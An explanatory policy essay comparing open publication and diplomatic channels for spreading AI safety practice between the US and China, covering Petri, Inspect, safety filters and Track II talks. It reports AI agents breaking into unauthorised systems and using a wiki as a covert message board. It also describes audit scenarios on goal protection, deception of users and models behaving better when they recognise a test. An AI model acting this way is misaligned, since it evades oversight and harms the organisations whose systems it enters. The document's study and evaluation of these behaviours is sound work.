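# Open release or diplomacy: two ways to spread AI safety practice to rival states

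## Why a state would want its rival's AI to be safer, and two ways to help

AI safety practice is the tools, tests, methods and working habits that developers use to find and reduce dangerous behaviour in their AI systems. A state or company that is good at it may want a rival to be good at it too, because an accident with a powerful AI system, or a criminal's misuse of one, can do harm far outside the country that built it. The state or company can publish what it knows for anyone to use, or share it through diplomacy, meaning both official talks between governments and unofficial meetings of experts. The main case today is the United States and China, which build the most advanced AI systems and regard each other as rivals in building them. In the best-documented precedent, the United States shared some of its ideas for safeguarding nuclear weapons with other nuclear powers, including the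 Soviet Union.

### Harm that crosses borders

AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on computers and networks with little supervision. In 2026, several entered systems their developers had not meant them to access. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), lists some of the cases. Agents belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, took over a German wiki and used it as a covert message board. They also broke into a non-public Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Anthropic, another American developer, disclosed four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests.

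Germany and Australia are American allies, which presumably made it easier for everyone to accept that these were accidents. Rivals might find that harder. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who thinks it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. An accident can therefore do harm both directly and through the reaction of a government that takes it for an attack. All the incidents above came from American companies, so China has at least as good a reason to want safer American AI as the United States has to want safer Chinese AI.

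Much the same reasoning applies to misuse. The Straits Times article also lists hacking of infrastructure and using AI to help build bioweapons among the risks that worry both countries. Strict safeguards on American models give Americans only limited protection if someone who wants to make a pathogen can use a Chinese model with weaker safeguards.

A state can help make its rival's AI safer without feeling any goodwill towards the rival. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) review why rivals have cooperated on strategic technology in the past. One reason is that some risks are beyond any single actor's power to manage. Another is that the country leading in a technology may share some of it without receiving anything in return, if sharing is feasible and serves its own interest.

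Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, applied this reasoning to any state that acquired nuclear weapons, and was willing to include India, Pakistan, China and Iran. "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this," he said of the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. He was complaining to Sanger and Broad, in *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007), about government lawyers who held that the technology was classified. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding quotes the remark in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). Agnew wanted to ensure that the people handling the weapons could not use them on their own authority.

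That aim is narrow, because a PAL does nothing to stop a government from using its own weapons on purpose. Much of AI safety practice has the same limit. It can help a rival government keep control of its AI systems, but it doesn't stop that government from using them however it likes.

Agnew attached no conditions about who the recipient was. Advice on AI tends to be more guarded, because help with safety can also make the rival stronger. As a crude model, suppose the help lowers the chance of a serious AI accident in the rival state by *p*, such an accident would do the helper harm *L*, and strengthening the rival would do the helper harm *C*. Helping is then worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*.

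Much of the disagreement about helping is about the size of these quantities. Someone worried about a pandemic or an uncontrollable agent will put *L* far higher than someone who expects accidents to stay local. *p* is small if the rival would have taken the precaution anyway or would ignore the advice. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Sheehan (2026) expects each country to reduce AI risks for its own security, whatever the other does. If he is right, help makes the most difference where the rival already wants a precaution but does not know how to build it.

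Sheehan's rule of thumb for *C* is that Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. The figures are only an illustration, and percentages of safety and capability are not interchangeable. Someone who thinks *L* is small could reasonably refuse even a 2 percent gain in capability. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) starts from the same premise, that a country may want its competitors to be safer for the sake of its own safety, but is more cautious. It suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss risk management protocols or incident reporting.

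### What there is to share

Ding also quotes Jason Matheny, who called in 2020 for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". Matheny was then a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, and, as CSET's *Eye on AI* (2020) notes, the founding director of CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. The analogy strains at one point, though. A PAL is a device, and a government can explain its design to another government. For AI nobody has a comparable lock. Sheehan writes that even the world's leading AI scientists do not know how to ensure that the technology remains safe as it grows more powerful. So the thing to share is a mixture of partial measures, of roughly four kinds:

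- Software tools, such as a program that puts a model through thousands of test tasks and records what it does in each.
- Published methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training shifts the model towards the answers they prefer.
- Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as a set of exercises that shows whether a model can help to discover a new pathogen or can evade the control of its human operator.
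- Organisational habits, such as a rule about which test results oblige a company to delay a release, and about who in the company can insist on the delay.

Safety practices differ a lot in how much of them can be written down. Anyone who has a program's code has the whole program. A company can also publish its rule for delaying a release, but applying the rule takes the judgement of staff who have had to decide, the week before a launch, whether an ambiguous test result was bad enough. This kind of unwritten know-how, which people learn by working with those who have it, is called tacit knowledge. Using tools and tests takes some tacit knowledge too. Testers have to know whether a model failed a test because it lacks the ability or because they set the test up badly.

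### Open release, official talks and Track II

Open release means publishing code, model weights, test sets or methods so that anyone may use them without asking or negotiating. (Model weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who has them can run the model.) A laboratory in Shanghai can download the same files as one in Toronto, and the publisher may never learn that either did.

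Diplomacy, unlike open release, lets a state choose who receives its help, and it can be more or less formal. Official talks, which diplomats call Track I, are meetings between government representatives who can commit their states. A current example is the US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed to the dialogue in September 2026.

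Track II means unofficial meetings of experts from rival countries, who cannot commit their governments. In July 2026, for example, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, and two Chinese bodies held a two-day dialogue on nuclear security at a centre outside Beijing that China and the United States had opened together ten years earlier. NTI reports that strategic competition has derailed official engagement on the subject since the centre opened, but the experts have met several times since 2018. One of the Chinese hosts was the State Nuclear Security Technology Center, which runs the building. Experts at unofficial meetings can therefore have close ties to the state, and they may well have colleagues who can sign agreements on its behalf.

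Track 1.5 falls between the two, with officials joining the experts in a private capacity. The officials can listen and try out ideas without committing their ministries to them.

Sheehan would use both the governmental dialogue and Track II for AI safety, and would keep Track II for the less sensitive subjects.

### Who the rival is, and who the sender is

"Rival state" here means a government together with the companies under it. The distinction between the government and its companies matters because companies build most of the advanced systems, so they are the ones that have to adopt safety practices. A ministry can promise that the country's developers will test their models for some danger while a laboratory there carries on as before. Engineers may also adopt a foreign test because they find it useful, without any official asking them to.

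The sender, too, may be a company, and its reasons may have little to do with national security. Bucknall and colleagues note that companies cooperate across rival jurisdictions because they depend on each other in a supply chain, or because they want their products to work together so that they keep access to a market. Academics may cooperate because a colleague abroad knows something they need. US and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers since 2017, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. The two governments have cooperated far less on AI.

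A fair amount of sharing therefore happens without any government deciding that its rival should be safer. This complicates the comparison between open release and diplomacy, because a publication by an American company may not reflect a decision by the US government.

### Five questions for comparing the channels

A channel may be able to convey nearly all of a testing program. How well it conveys the habit of delaying a release when the tests look bad depends on how much tacit knowledge people can pick up through it.

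A state that shares safety practices with a rival might also get back a new test, a correction to an old one, or some knowledge of how the other side works. Sheehan says research on the safety of the most advanced systems is newer in China than in the United States, but he thinks future breakthroughs may just as well come from Chinese researchers. He also thinks Americans could learn from how China regulates AI, including its mandatory registration and testing of models, without copying its controls on speech.

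A sender will also want assurance of use, meaning evidence that the recipient applies the practice, and applies it to the systems that matter. The second part is harder to establish. A developer could run a foreign test on its public chatbot, report the results in good faith, and never run it on a model it builds for the military. Sheehan sets a more modest standard for talks. He argues that American officials cannot simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk very seriously, but can often tell during a dialogue whether the other side has put real thought into it. He grants that this evidence of understanding does not guarantee action.

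The cost *C* in the bargain above represents what the sender gives away. The main worry is capability leakage, which happens when shared safety work also helps the recipient build more powerful systems. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety technique that also improves a model's performance. They add that tests for chemical, biological or nuclear dangers can expose information that is sensitive for national security, and that joint work might let one side plant a backdoor, a hidden way in, in infrastructure that both will use. A separate problem, risk compensation, affects *p*. It means taking more risk because a safeguard has made each act safer, as when a driver with better brakes drives faster. If a rival responds to better safeguards by deploying AI more boldly, the chance of an accident falls by less than the helper expected,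 and it could even rise.

Finally, sharing might reassure the other government about the sender's intentions. Sheehan argues that leaders who know nothing about the other country's testing will assume it is giving up on safety to win the race. How far sharing corrects that belief depends on whether it is a costly signal, meaning an act that a sender with hostile or selfish aims would be less willing to perform. If a company would have published a tool anyway to win customers, the publication is weak evidence of what its government intends.

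A sender can use both channels. A company can publish a test while its government and the rival government discuss how to interpret the results, and experts can work out a method in private meetings and publish it afterwards. The order matters because a sender can nearly always publish later what it first shared in private, but once it has published something, it can no longer offer it in a negotiation.

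## How an open release carries safety practice to a rival

A developer that publishes a safety tool has done its part once the files are online. The tool makes a rival's AI safer only if someone in the rival state finds it, gets it working on a different model and perhaps in a different language, and acts on the results. That person might be an engineer at a Chinese company who is preparing a chatbot for release and suspects that it sometimes lies to its users.

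### Deciding, reviewing, licensing and posting

The developer first decides what to publish. Releasing code that works on any model is an easier decision than releasing notes on how the company's own models misbehaved and what its staff did about it. A release can fail at this stage if the developer withholds the part that a foreign laboratory lacks.

Colleagues then review the files for company secrets and for anything that would help someone misuse a model or build a stronger one. An overcautious reviewer can cut so much that the release is barely useful, but once the files are public, the company cannot take back anything a careless reviewer missed.

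Next the developer picks a licence. The tools in this section use the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence. Both let anyone use, change and pass on the files, for profit or not, as long as they keep the legal notices. If the developer allowed only academic use, the Chinese company's lawyers would probably tell the engineer not to use the tool.

Finally, the developer posts the files on a public site. If the recipient's network blocks that site, the engineer has to rely on a copy someone else has posted elsewhere.

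### Petri, an auditing tool

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a program that uses AI models to test another AI model for behaviour such as deceiving users or undermining human oversight. According to Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), researchers who build such a test by hand have to write a scenario, construct a simulated workplace for the model to act in, run the model and read the transcripts. Petri automates most of this. Its developers once spent more than an afternoon building a test of whether models' answers depend on their written reasoning, and a few months later they rebuilt it with Petri in about 15 minutes.

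An audit has four components:

- **Scenario instructions**, which Anthropic calls seed instructions, describe a situation in ordinary English. In one of them, a partner in a wealth management firm asks an AI adviser to recommend investments. The files that the adviser can open include a notice that from tomorrow it will have new instructions to push every client towards high-risk investments, which earn the firm more in fees. The test is whether the adviser tries to protect its present goals.
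- **The auditor** is a model that turns those instructions into a live situation. It plays the partner, writes the system prompt (the standing instructions under which the adviser works), and makes up the files and the output of any software that the adviser uses. If the adviser refuses to go along with something, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach.
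- **The target** is the model under test, here the adviser.
- **The judge** is a model that reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on each of 36 dimensions, most of them kinds of bad behaviour. It has to pick out quotations before it writes its assessment, because Anthropic found that it invented fewer details that way.

For its first published test, Anthropic put 14 target models through 111 scenarios. Five models served as both auditors and judges, to make the results less dependent on any one model's quirks. Each target went through 555 conversations (111 × 5), and all five judges scored every conversation, giving each target 2,775 sets of scores (555 × 5). Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were roughly tied as the best behaved on most dimensions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates that Anthropic found concerning. Anthropic presented the test as a pilot.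 The scores are useful for comparing models but mean little on their own, because they depend on how many of the scenarios encourage the behaviour being measured.

In January 2026, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* added 70 scenarios and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages before the target sees them. With version 3.0, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds tools for testing AI, so that people would trust Petri's results as independent of any AI company. IT Brief New Zealand reported the move in May 2026. The documentation for version 3, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 scenarios and 38 scoring dimensions. SourceForge, which hosts a copy of Petri, lists its licence as MIT.

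### From download to decision

Suppose the engineer with the suspect chatbot comes across Petri. Installing it takes one command, but getting sensible results can take much longer, as Anthropic found with Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A model has to write its request in a fixed format to open a file or send an email in a simulated workplace. Kimi K2, which Anthropic reached through an intermediary service, often got the format wrong, as did an open model from OpenAI. Anthropic warned that this made both models' results harder to interpret. A model that cannot open the file containing the temptation will not misuse it, so a faulty setup can be mistaken for good behaviour.

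If the chatbot serves Chinese users, the engineer also has to adapt the scenarios to China, which is harder than translating them. In one experiment, Anthropic hid evidence of wrongdoing in a fictional company's files, in some cases with a remark that the FDA, the American food and drug regulator, must not find out. A Chinese version needs a Chinese regulator, and the engineer has to decide whether reporting the company to the authorities counts as good behavior. Anthropic thinks current models generally should not do this, partly because they misunderstand what they see. For example, some tried to report a company that was secretly releasing clean water into the ocean.

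Another problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in normal use. Anthropic's auditor had an easily recognised style, using the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do in real chats. An auditor that writes Chinese will have its own habits, which someone has to find and correct. The new filter in Petri 2.0 and rewritten scenarios together brought a median drop of 47.3 percent in signs that Claude models had recognised the test, so many signs remained.

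The most promising remedy is to give the auditor real system prompts, software tools and codebases instead of having it invent them. When researchers on a fellowship at Anthropic did this in audits of whether models cheat at their tasks, the audits' average win rate for realism rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent, and the models cheated about as often as before. A publisher cannot include the equivalent material for the chatbot in the package, so the Chinese engineer would have to supply it from the chatbot's own deployment.

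To run Petri, the engineer also needs an auditor and a judge. Meridian Labs uses Claude models for both in its examples, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its service in mainland China. A Chinese model can fill either role, although the choice of model affects the results. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the auditor, it mistook itself for the target in about a tenth of the transcripts. GPT-5, as judge, appeared to score OpenAI's models leniently. Anthropic had also tuned the judge's instructions for one Claude model, so an engineer who uses another judge should check its scores by hand.

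A full run takes a few hours and costs a fair amount in model fees. Meridian Labs also warns that companies may block an account that sends too many harmful requests, and a thorough audit sends many.

The engineer may then find that the chatbot lies in some of the scenarios. The company can still decide that the scenarios were far-fetched and launch on schedule.

As a rough illustration, suppose a laboratory has an 80 percent chance of completing each of five steps: finding the tool, adapting it, running it properly, reading the results correctly and acting on them. If the chances were independent, it would complete all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). They are not independent, so real laboratories will vary more than this suggests. A company with a strong safety team will probably complete all five steps, while a company without one may not complete any. Open release therefore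 helps laboratories most when they already employ people who want the tool and know how to use it.

### What stays in the laboratory

Anyone who downloads Petri gets a lot of finished work, but each piece of it leaves the recipient with something to provide:

| In the package | Left to the recipient |
|---|---|
| More than 170 scenario instructions | Scenarios that fit its own products, users and laws |
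| An auditor that can simulate a workplace | The prompts, tools and code of its real workplace |
| A scoring guide with 38 dimensions | A score at which a model is too dangerous to release |
| A viewer for reading transcripts | The judgement to tell a real fault from an artefact of the test |
| Published results for other companies' models | A way to correct the faults in its own |

Anthropic has written down some of its know-how, which helps users run the tests. For instance, it advises them to describe scenarios in detail because current models are poor at inventing realistic ones. It also advises them to check the judge against transcripts that people have read themselves.

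Petri gives far less help with what comes after testing. It has no threshold, and Anthropic could not simply add one, because the scores are only comparative. The engineer cannot learn from a high deception score how to retrain the chatbot to stop lying, or how to make sure that it hasn't merely learned to lie more carefully. The package certainly cannot supply a manager willing to hold back a finished product. Anthropic's staff have presumably gained tacit knowledge by using Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, but a foreign engineer who downloads the files gets none of it.

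### Inspect, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard

Petri runs on Inspect, a more general framework for testing language models from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI. UK AISI's *Inspect* describes a test as a set of questions or tasks, a procedure for the model to tackle them, and a rule for scoring the outcome. The recipient has to supply a model and decide what to test it for. According to Interoperable Europe, UK AISI chose the MIT licence so that organisations anywhere in the world could run Inspect.

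People who do not want to write their own tests can take them from a companion library, Inspect Evals (Generality Labs, *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, 23 November 2026). Generality Labs, a London non-profit, maintains the library, although the package still names UK AISI as its author.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a filter that developers can place between a chatbot and its users to catch harmful messages. OpenAI announced it in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) as a research preview, with open weights in two sizes under the Apache 2.0 licence. OpenAI does not offer it as an online service, so developers need their own hardware. The larger model fits on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. Developers also have to write the policy, because the model classifies messages by whatever rules it is given. The same filter could enforce a rule against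 instructions for making explosives or a rule against criticising the government. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with ROOST, a non-profit that promotes open safety tools, offers advice on writing the policy.

Qwen3Guard, which the Chinese technology company Alibaba released in September 2025, is also a filter with open weights under the Apache 2.0 licence. It covers 119 languages and dialects and comes in three sizes, the smallest of which needs only modest hardware. Unlike OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, it has a built-in policy, so the recipient has less work to do but less control over the outcome. It sorts messages into safe, unsafe and controversial, and leaves the recipient to decide how to treat the controversial ones. Its categories of unsafe content include "politically sensitive topics". An American company could use Qwen3Guard without asking permission, but it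 would adopt Alibaba's idea of what is harmful unless it retrained the model.

### Reach without negotiation

UK AISI published eleven versions of Inspect in October 2026. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) records that one of them added support for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer model from Moonshot AI. Another fixed a bug that stopped tests from starting on some Windows computers with Chinese, Japanese or Korean settings. These were routine programming tasks, and UK AISI did not have to raise them at a meeting with Chinese officials first.

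Each additional user also costs the publisher almost nothing. Most of the cost is in writing and maintaining the tool, which UK AISI would have to do for its own tests anyway. By May 2026, pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* page had counted about 115.5 million downloads of Inspect, though this figure includes automated traffic and is a poor measure of how many people use it.

Publication can reach people whom diplomacy would probably miss. A government that sends a delegation to AI safety talks is likely to choose people from its ministries and largest developers, and unlikely to include a start-up that has adapted someone else's open model for hospitals. The start-up can still download Inspect on the same day as everyone else. A laboratory that doesn't want foreigners to know what it is testing can download it too. Generality Labs explains how to download test materials on one computer and copy them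 to another with no network connection. However, the publisher learns nothing about such use.

A published tool also remains available during a diplomatic crisis, because a government that breaks off talks cannot delete files from the other country's computers. But a copy can stop working if it isn't updated. In October 2026 UK AISI had to repair Inspect's connection to one company's models because the company had changed its online service. Anyone with an old copy and no access to updates would no longer have been able to run those tests. This risk is smaller for a laboratory that tests its own model on its own machines.

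### No help desk and no recall

The maintainers of an open tool choose which problems to fix, and they can only fix those they hear about. Generality Labs accepts code changes only from contributors it has approved in advance. It asks everyone else to report the fault and upload the logs of the test that went wrong. The Chinese engineer could do that for a model already on the market. But a company with an unreleased chatbot that lies is unlikely to send the evidence to a non-profit in London, so the engineer would have to solve the problem alone. The people who know the tool best also can't tailor it to a chatbot they have never seen.

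The publisher cannot recall a release. Deleting the original files doesn't remove the copies, and the licence lets people keep using and sharing them. If the tool is faulty, the publisher can post a correction but cannot make anyone install it. Until UK AISI corrected the fault on 6 October 2026, two of Inspect's scoring rules could award a perfect score when the expected answer became blank in processing. Later that month, UK AISI fixed another fault that had let an AI agent's commands go unrecorded during a test. A laboratory still running an older version may be getting false reassurance, and UK AISI has no list of users to warn.

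Publishers are cautious about what they release, and most cautious about tests for the gravest dangers. Data Phoenix reported that when UK AISI tested five models in 2024, it used more than 600 expert-written questions on chemistry and biology, which it kept private. UK AISI gives anyone Inspect, its software for running tests, but publishing questions like these could point people to knowledge that would help them make a weapon. The questions also lose much of their value once they are public, because a developer can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model's score then has little to do with its real ability. A rival laboratory that wants to know whether its model could help someone start a pandemic can download the software, but it will have to write the most sensitive questions itself or persuade someone to share them privately.

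## How official talks and Track II exchanges carry safety practice

In a private meeting, officials and experts can give one trusted recipient something they would never publish, such as UK AISI's test questions on chemistry and biology. The recipient can also ask questions. The Chinese engineer with the lying chatbot could describe the problem to someone who has run many audits and find out what they would try next. But someone has to arrange that conversation, and most diplomatic meetings don't bring engineers and auditors together.

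### Inside a Track II exchange

A Track II exchange begins with a convener, an organisation that raises the money, sends the invitations and vouches for the guests. It helps to have a convener on each side, because a government is likely to distrust a meeting that only foreigners have organised. NTI had two Chinese partners for the July 2026 dialogue on nuclear security.

The conveners look for participants who know the subject and can get officials to listen afterwards, so they often choose former officials. *2026 U.S.-China Track II Economic Dialogue Convened in Shanghai* (2026), from the Shanghai finance institute SAIF, describes an example from economics. SAIF convened the 30th round of a dialogue that began in 2010. A former executive vice mayor of Shanghai led the Chinese delegation, and Charlene Barshefsky, a former US trade representative, led the American one.

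Eminent guests can be the wrong people to invite to talks on AI safety. A former negotiator can explain why a company should test a model before releasing it, but probably not how to tell whether a worrying result means the model is dangerous or the test is badly designed. An engineer could explain that, but would need their employer's permission to attend and would have less influence on a minister afterwards.

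Next, the conveners agree on an agenda, partly so that nobody has to refuse to answer a question. The July 2026 agenda covered topics that experts can discuss without describing their own country's weapons: the use of AI in nuclear security (to detect intruders, for example), the security of new types of reactor, and international governance, including norms against attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities.

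The participants also need a rule about what they may repeat. SAIF's economic dialogue is off the record. Many other meetings use the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear as long as they do not reveal who said it. Such rules help people share safety practice because much of the know-how consists of past mistakes. A tester is more likely to admit that her team misread an alarming result if the story will not appear in a newspaper under her company's name. These rules also make it hard for outsiders to find out what a meeting achieved.

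In July 2026, members of both delegations presented their analyses, looked for shared goals, and ended with a session on what their governments could do together. The two sides can begin much further apart when they discuss AI, judging by Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by someone who has taken part in several such discussions. The Chinese participants mostly wanted to talk about existing problems, such as American chip restrictions, the registration of models with regulators, and copyright in training data, while the Americans wanted to talk about future systems that might deceive people or escape their control. Some of the Chinese experts asked why a country without a basic federal AI law should lead the conversation about safety. The Americans replied that California had a law on advanced AI and that federal consumer protection rules already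 applied.

The Americans also suggested that the two countries could work together on testing and risk standards without sharing their core models. They could start with red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses), biosecurity assessments, or controls on what agents may do. Some proposed that both countries build a shutdown switch into their most advanced systems.

These are still topics, which participants cannot put into practice at home. To pass on a practice, the group would have to work through a case. An American tester might bring the transcript of an audit in which the judge gave a model 7 out of 10 for deception, and explain why she disregarded the score. A Chinese colleague might disagree with her decision because a phrase in the transcript means something else in Chinese. An hour of this would convey some of the judgement that no one has managed to write into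 Petri, but it would take up a fair part of a two-day meeting.

Some exchanges end with a joint statement. To draft one, the participants have to find out which words they agree on, but everyone must be able to defend the text at home, so it usually stays general. After the July 2026 meeting, NTI reported that the participants had identified next steps, but NTI did not list them.

Finally, the participants tell their governments what they heard. A former official may do it over lunch with old colleagues, while a researcher at a state institute may have to write a report. The government can ignore both. If it takes an interest, a ministry still has to pass the practice to a company, which has to pass it to the engineers who test the models, none of whom were at the meeting. Track 1.5 talks remove one step, because the official attends the meeting and can ask the expert what a vague phrase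 meant.

### What governments can do that experts cannot

Experts can agree that governments should warn each other about AI accidents, but only governments can set up the warning system. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, an American international broadcaster, that both countries would first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be for one to notify the other. They would probably also need some technical staff to run the system.

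The two sides could find it hard to agree on a threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If OpenAI's agents had taken over a Chinese wiki instead of a German one, the incident would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. Stephen Wu, an investor who commented on the plan in The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would be at each end of the line.

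Governments can require companies to adopt safety practices that a Track II group can only recommend. If two governments agreed that developers should test every advanced model for the ability to escape human control, each could make the test a legal requirement.

Officials may also know things that outside experts don't, such as classified test results or what an intelligence agency has learned about an attack. They can share some of this with a rival if their rules allow it. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful in tense periods but will last only if both sides can protect the sensitive information that passes through it. Experts without access to secrets have less to offer but are also less likely to give away something important by mistake.

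Official talks tend to be slow because officials need instructions before they speak and approval before they agree. Officials may also be the wrong people for a technical conversation. After the United States and China held their first AI dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, some on the American side complained privately that the Chinese delegation was mostly diplomats and general policy officials. According to Geopolitechs, they felt that the talks had not seriously engaged with the risks of the most advanced systems. Such a delegation could report that Americans worry about deceptive models, but it could not have learned much about how to test for them.

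Official talks also depend on the state of the wider relationship. The experts who met in July 2026 were continuing discussions on nuclear security that their governments had let lapse. Similarly, after the Geneva talks on AI, think tanks, experts and companies kept meeting while the official dialogue stalled for two years. Unofficial contact seems to survive partly because it commits nobody to anything, so neither government has much to gain by stopping it.

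That makes Track II a good way to preserve relationships until officials are ready to talk again, though it is less clear how much safety practice these exchanges have spread.

### What unofficial meetings on AI have produced

The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened the best-known early meetings in Geneva in July and October 2023. The *Financial Times* reported the following January that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts there, including people from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. These meetings are more promising than most for passing on know-how because they included people from companies that build advanced models. But they were confidential, and there is no public record of any participant adopting a test or working habit from them.

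The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists, are better documented. The scientists met near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice in September 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025, and published a statement each time. In Beijing, they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, and deceiving its developers.

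Leading Chinese and Western scientists were able to agree on this list of red lines, and a regulator in China or a Western country could cite it. A developer that wanted to respect the first red line would need much more, starting with tasks that test whether a model can copy itself and a score at which to stop development.

*The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) counts a dozen Track 1.5 and Track II discussions between Chinese and Western groups since 2023. Thorbecke gives no source for the figure and does not say whether it counts repeated rounds of one series separately, so it is only a rough guide to the amount of contact.

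She also cites figures from Concordia AI, which publishes an annual report on AI safety in China. The number of Chinese papers published each month on the safety of the most advanced AI rose roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. However, only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any of their releases over the past year.

The rise in research is encouraging, but it does not show that the dialogues had an effect. Chinese researchers had other reasons to work on safety, including the arrival of agents that can do real damage, and they could read foreign papers without meeting anyone. A developer's account of adopting a particular test after a particular meeting would be better evidence. Rules against attribution make such accounts rare, so the dialogues may have achieved more than anyone can show. The safest reading is that they have produced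 statements and acquaintances, while any effect on how developers test their models remains unproven.

### The official record, from Geneva to Shenzhen

At the Geneva talks of May 2024, the American delegation focused on the misuse of AI, including possible misuse by China, while the Chinese delegation focused on American restrictions on China's AI industry. Xiao Qian (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, notes that the two countries then held no formal AI dialogue for two years. Xiao, who works on security and AI governance at Tsinghua University, wants the renewed talks to manage shared risks and build technical confidence, but accepts that they cannot end the competition.

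Geopolitechs credits much of the revival to Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find software weaknesses and may be able to turn them quickly into working attacks. If American officials began to require reviews before the release of such models, they would have a reason to want similar reviews in China. Otherwise only American companies would slow down, and criminals could get the same capabilities from a Chinese model.

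President Trump and President Xi agreed at their May 2026 summit in Beijing that their governments would hold talks on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Two months later, Quartz (2026) reported that the ministry had made no further public comment and that the talks were still only planned for September.

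They began that month, about four months after the agreement in Beijing, as part of a round of trade negotiations in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson who called it the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led the two teams, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

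On 25 September, at the end of a summit in Washington, the White House announced the Super Intelligence Dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the next exchange was to take place by November. China announced the same two arrangements but called the first the China–US AI Dialogue. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording and kept its own.

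The two governments also want different things from the dialogue. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent suggested that it could cover responses to uncontrollable agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to groups outside government. Three days after the Washington announcement, a Chinese spokesperson welcomed the talks but insisted that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Some Chinese analysts fear that a two-country arrangement would weaken China's claim to speak for developing countries.

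The clearest official reference to sharing safety practice came on 10 November, when Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and also mentioned practices for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. His prepared remarks appear in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

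This is close to what a safety-minded government would want from an official channel, though Bessent was describing an expectation, not an agreement. "Best practices" could mean anything from a slide on the importance of testing to a week of American and Chinese testers reviewing each other's methods. Economic officials lead the dialogue, so a detailed review would require them to bring technical staff or set up a separate working group.

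Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. According to Global Times (2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination to address the safety risks of AI, and said that AI must always remain under human control. The Chinese account of the meeting contained little new apart from an agreement to write an action plan for the overall relationship. The United States had not published an account when Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026) appeared.

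A day after the meeting, Bessent announced a further understanding about military AI. He gave two versions of it in one television interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). One was that humans should be involved in any military decision the technology makes, and the other was that no major military operation should start without human involvement. An autonomous drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the broader rule but might comply with the narrower one. A written text could settle which rule the presidents meant, but the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

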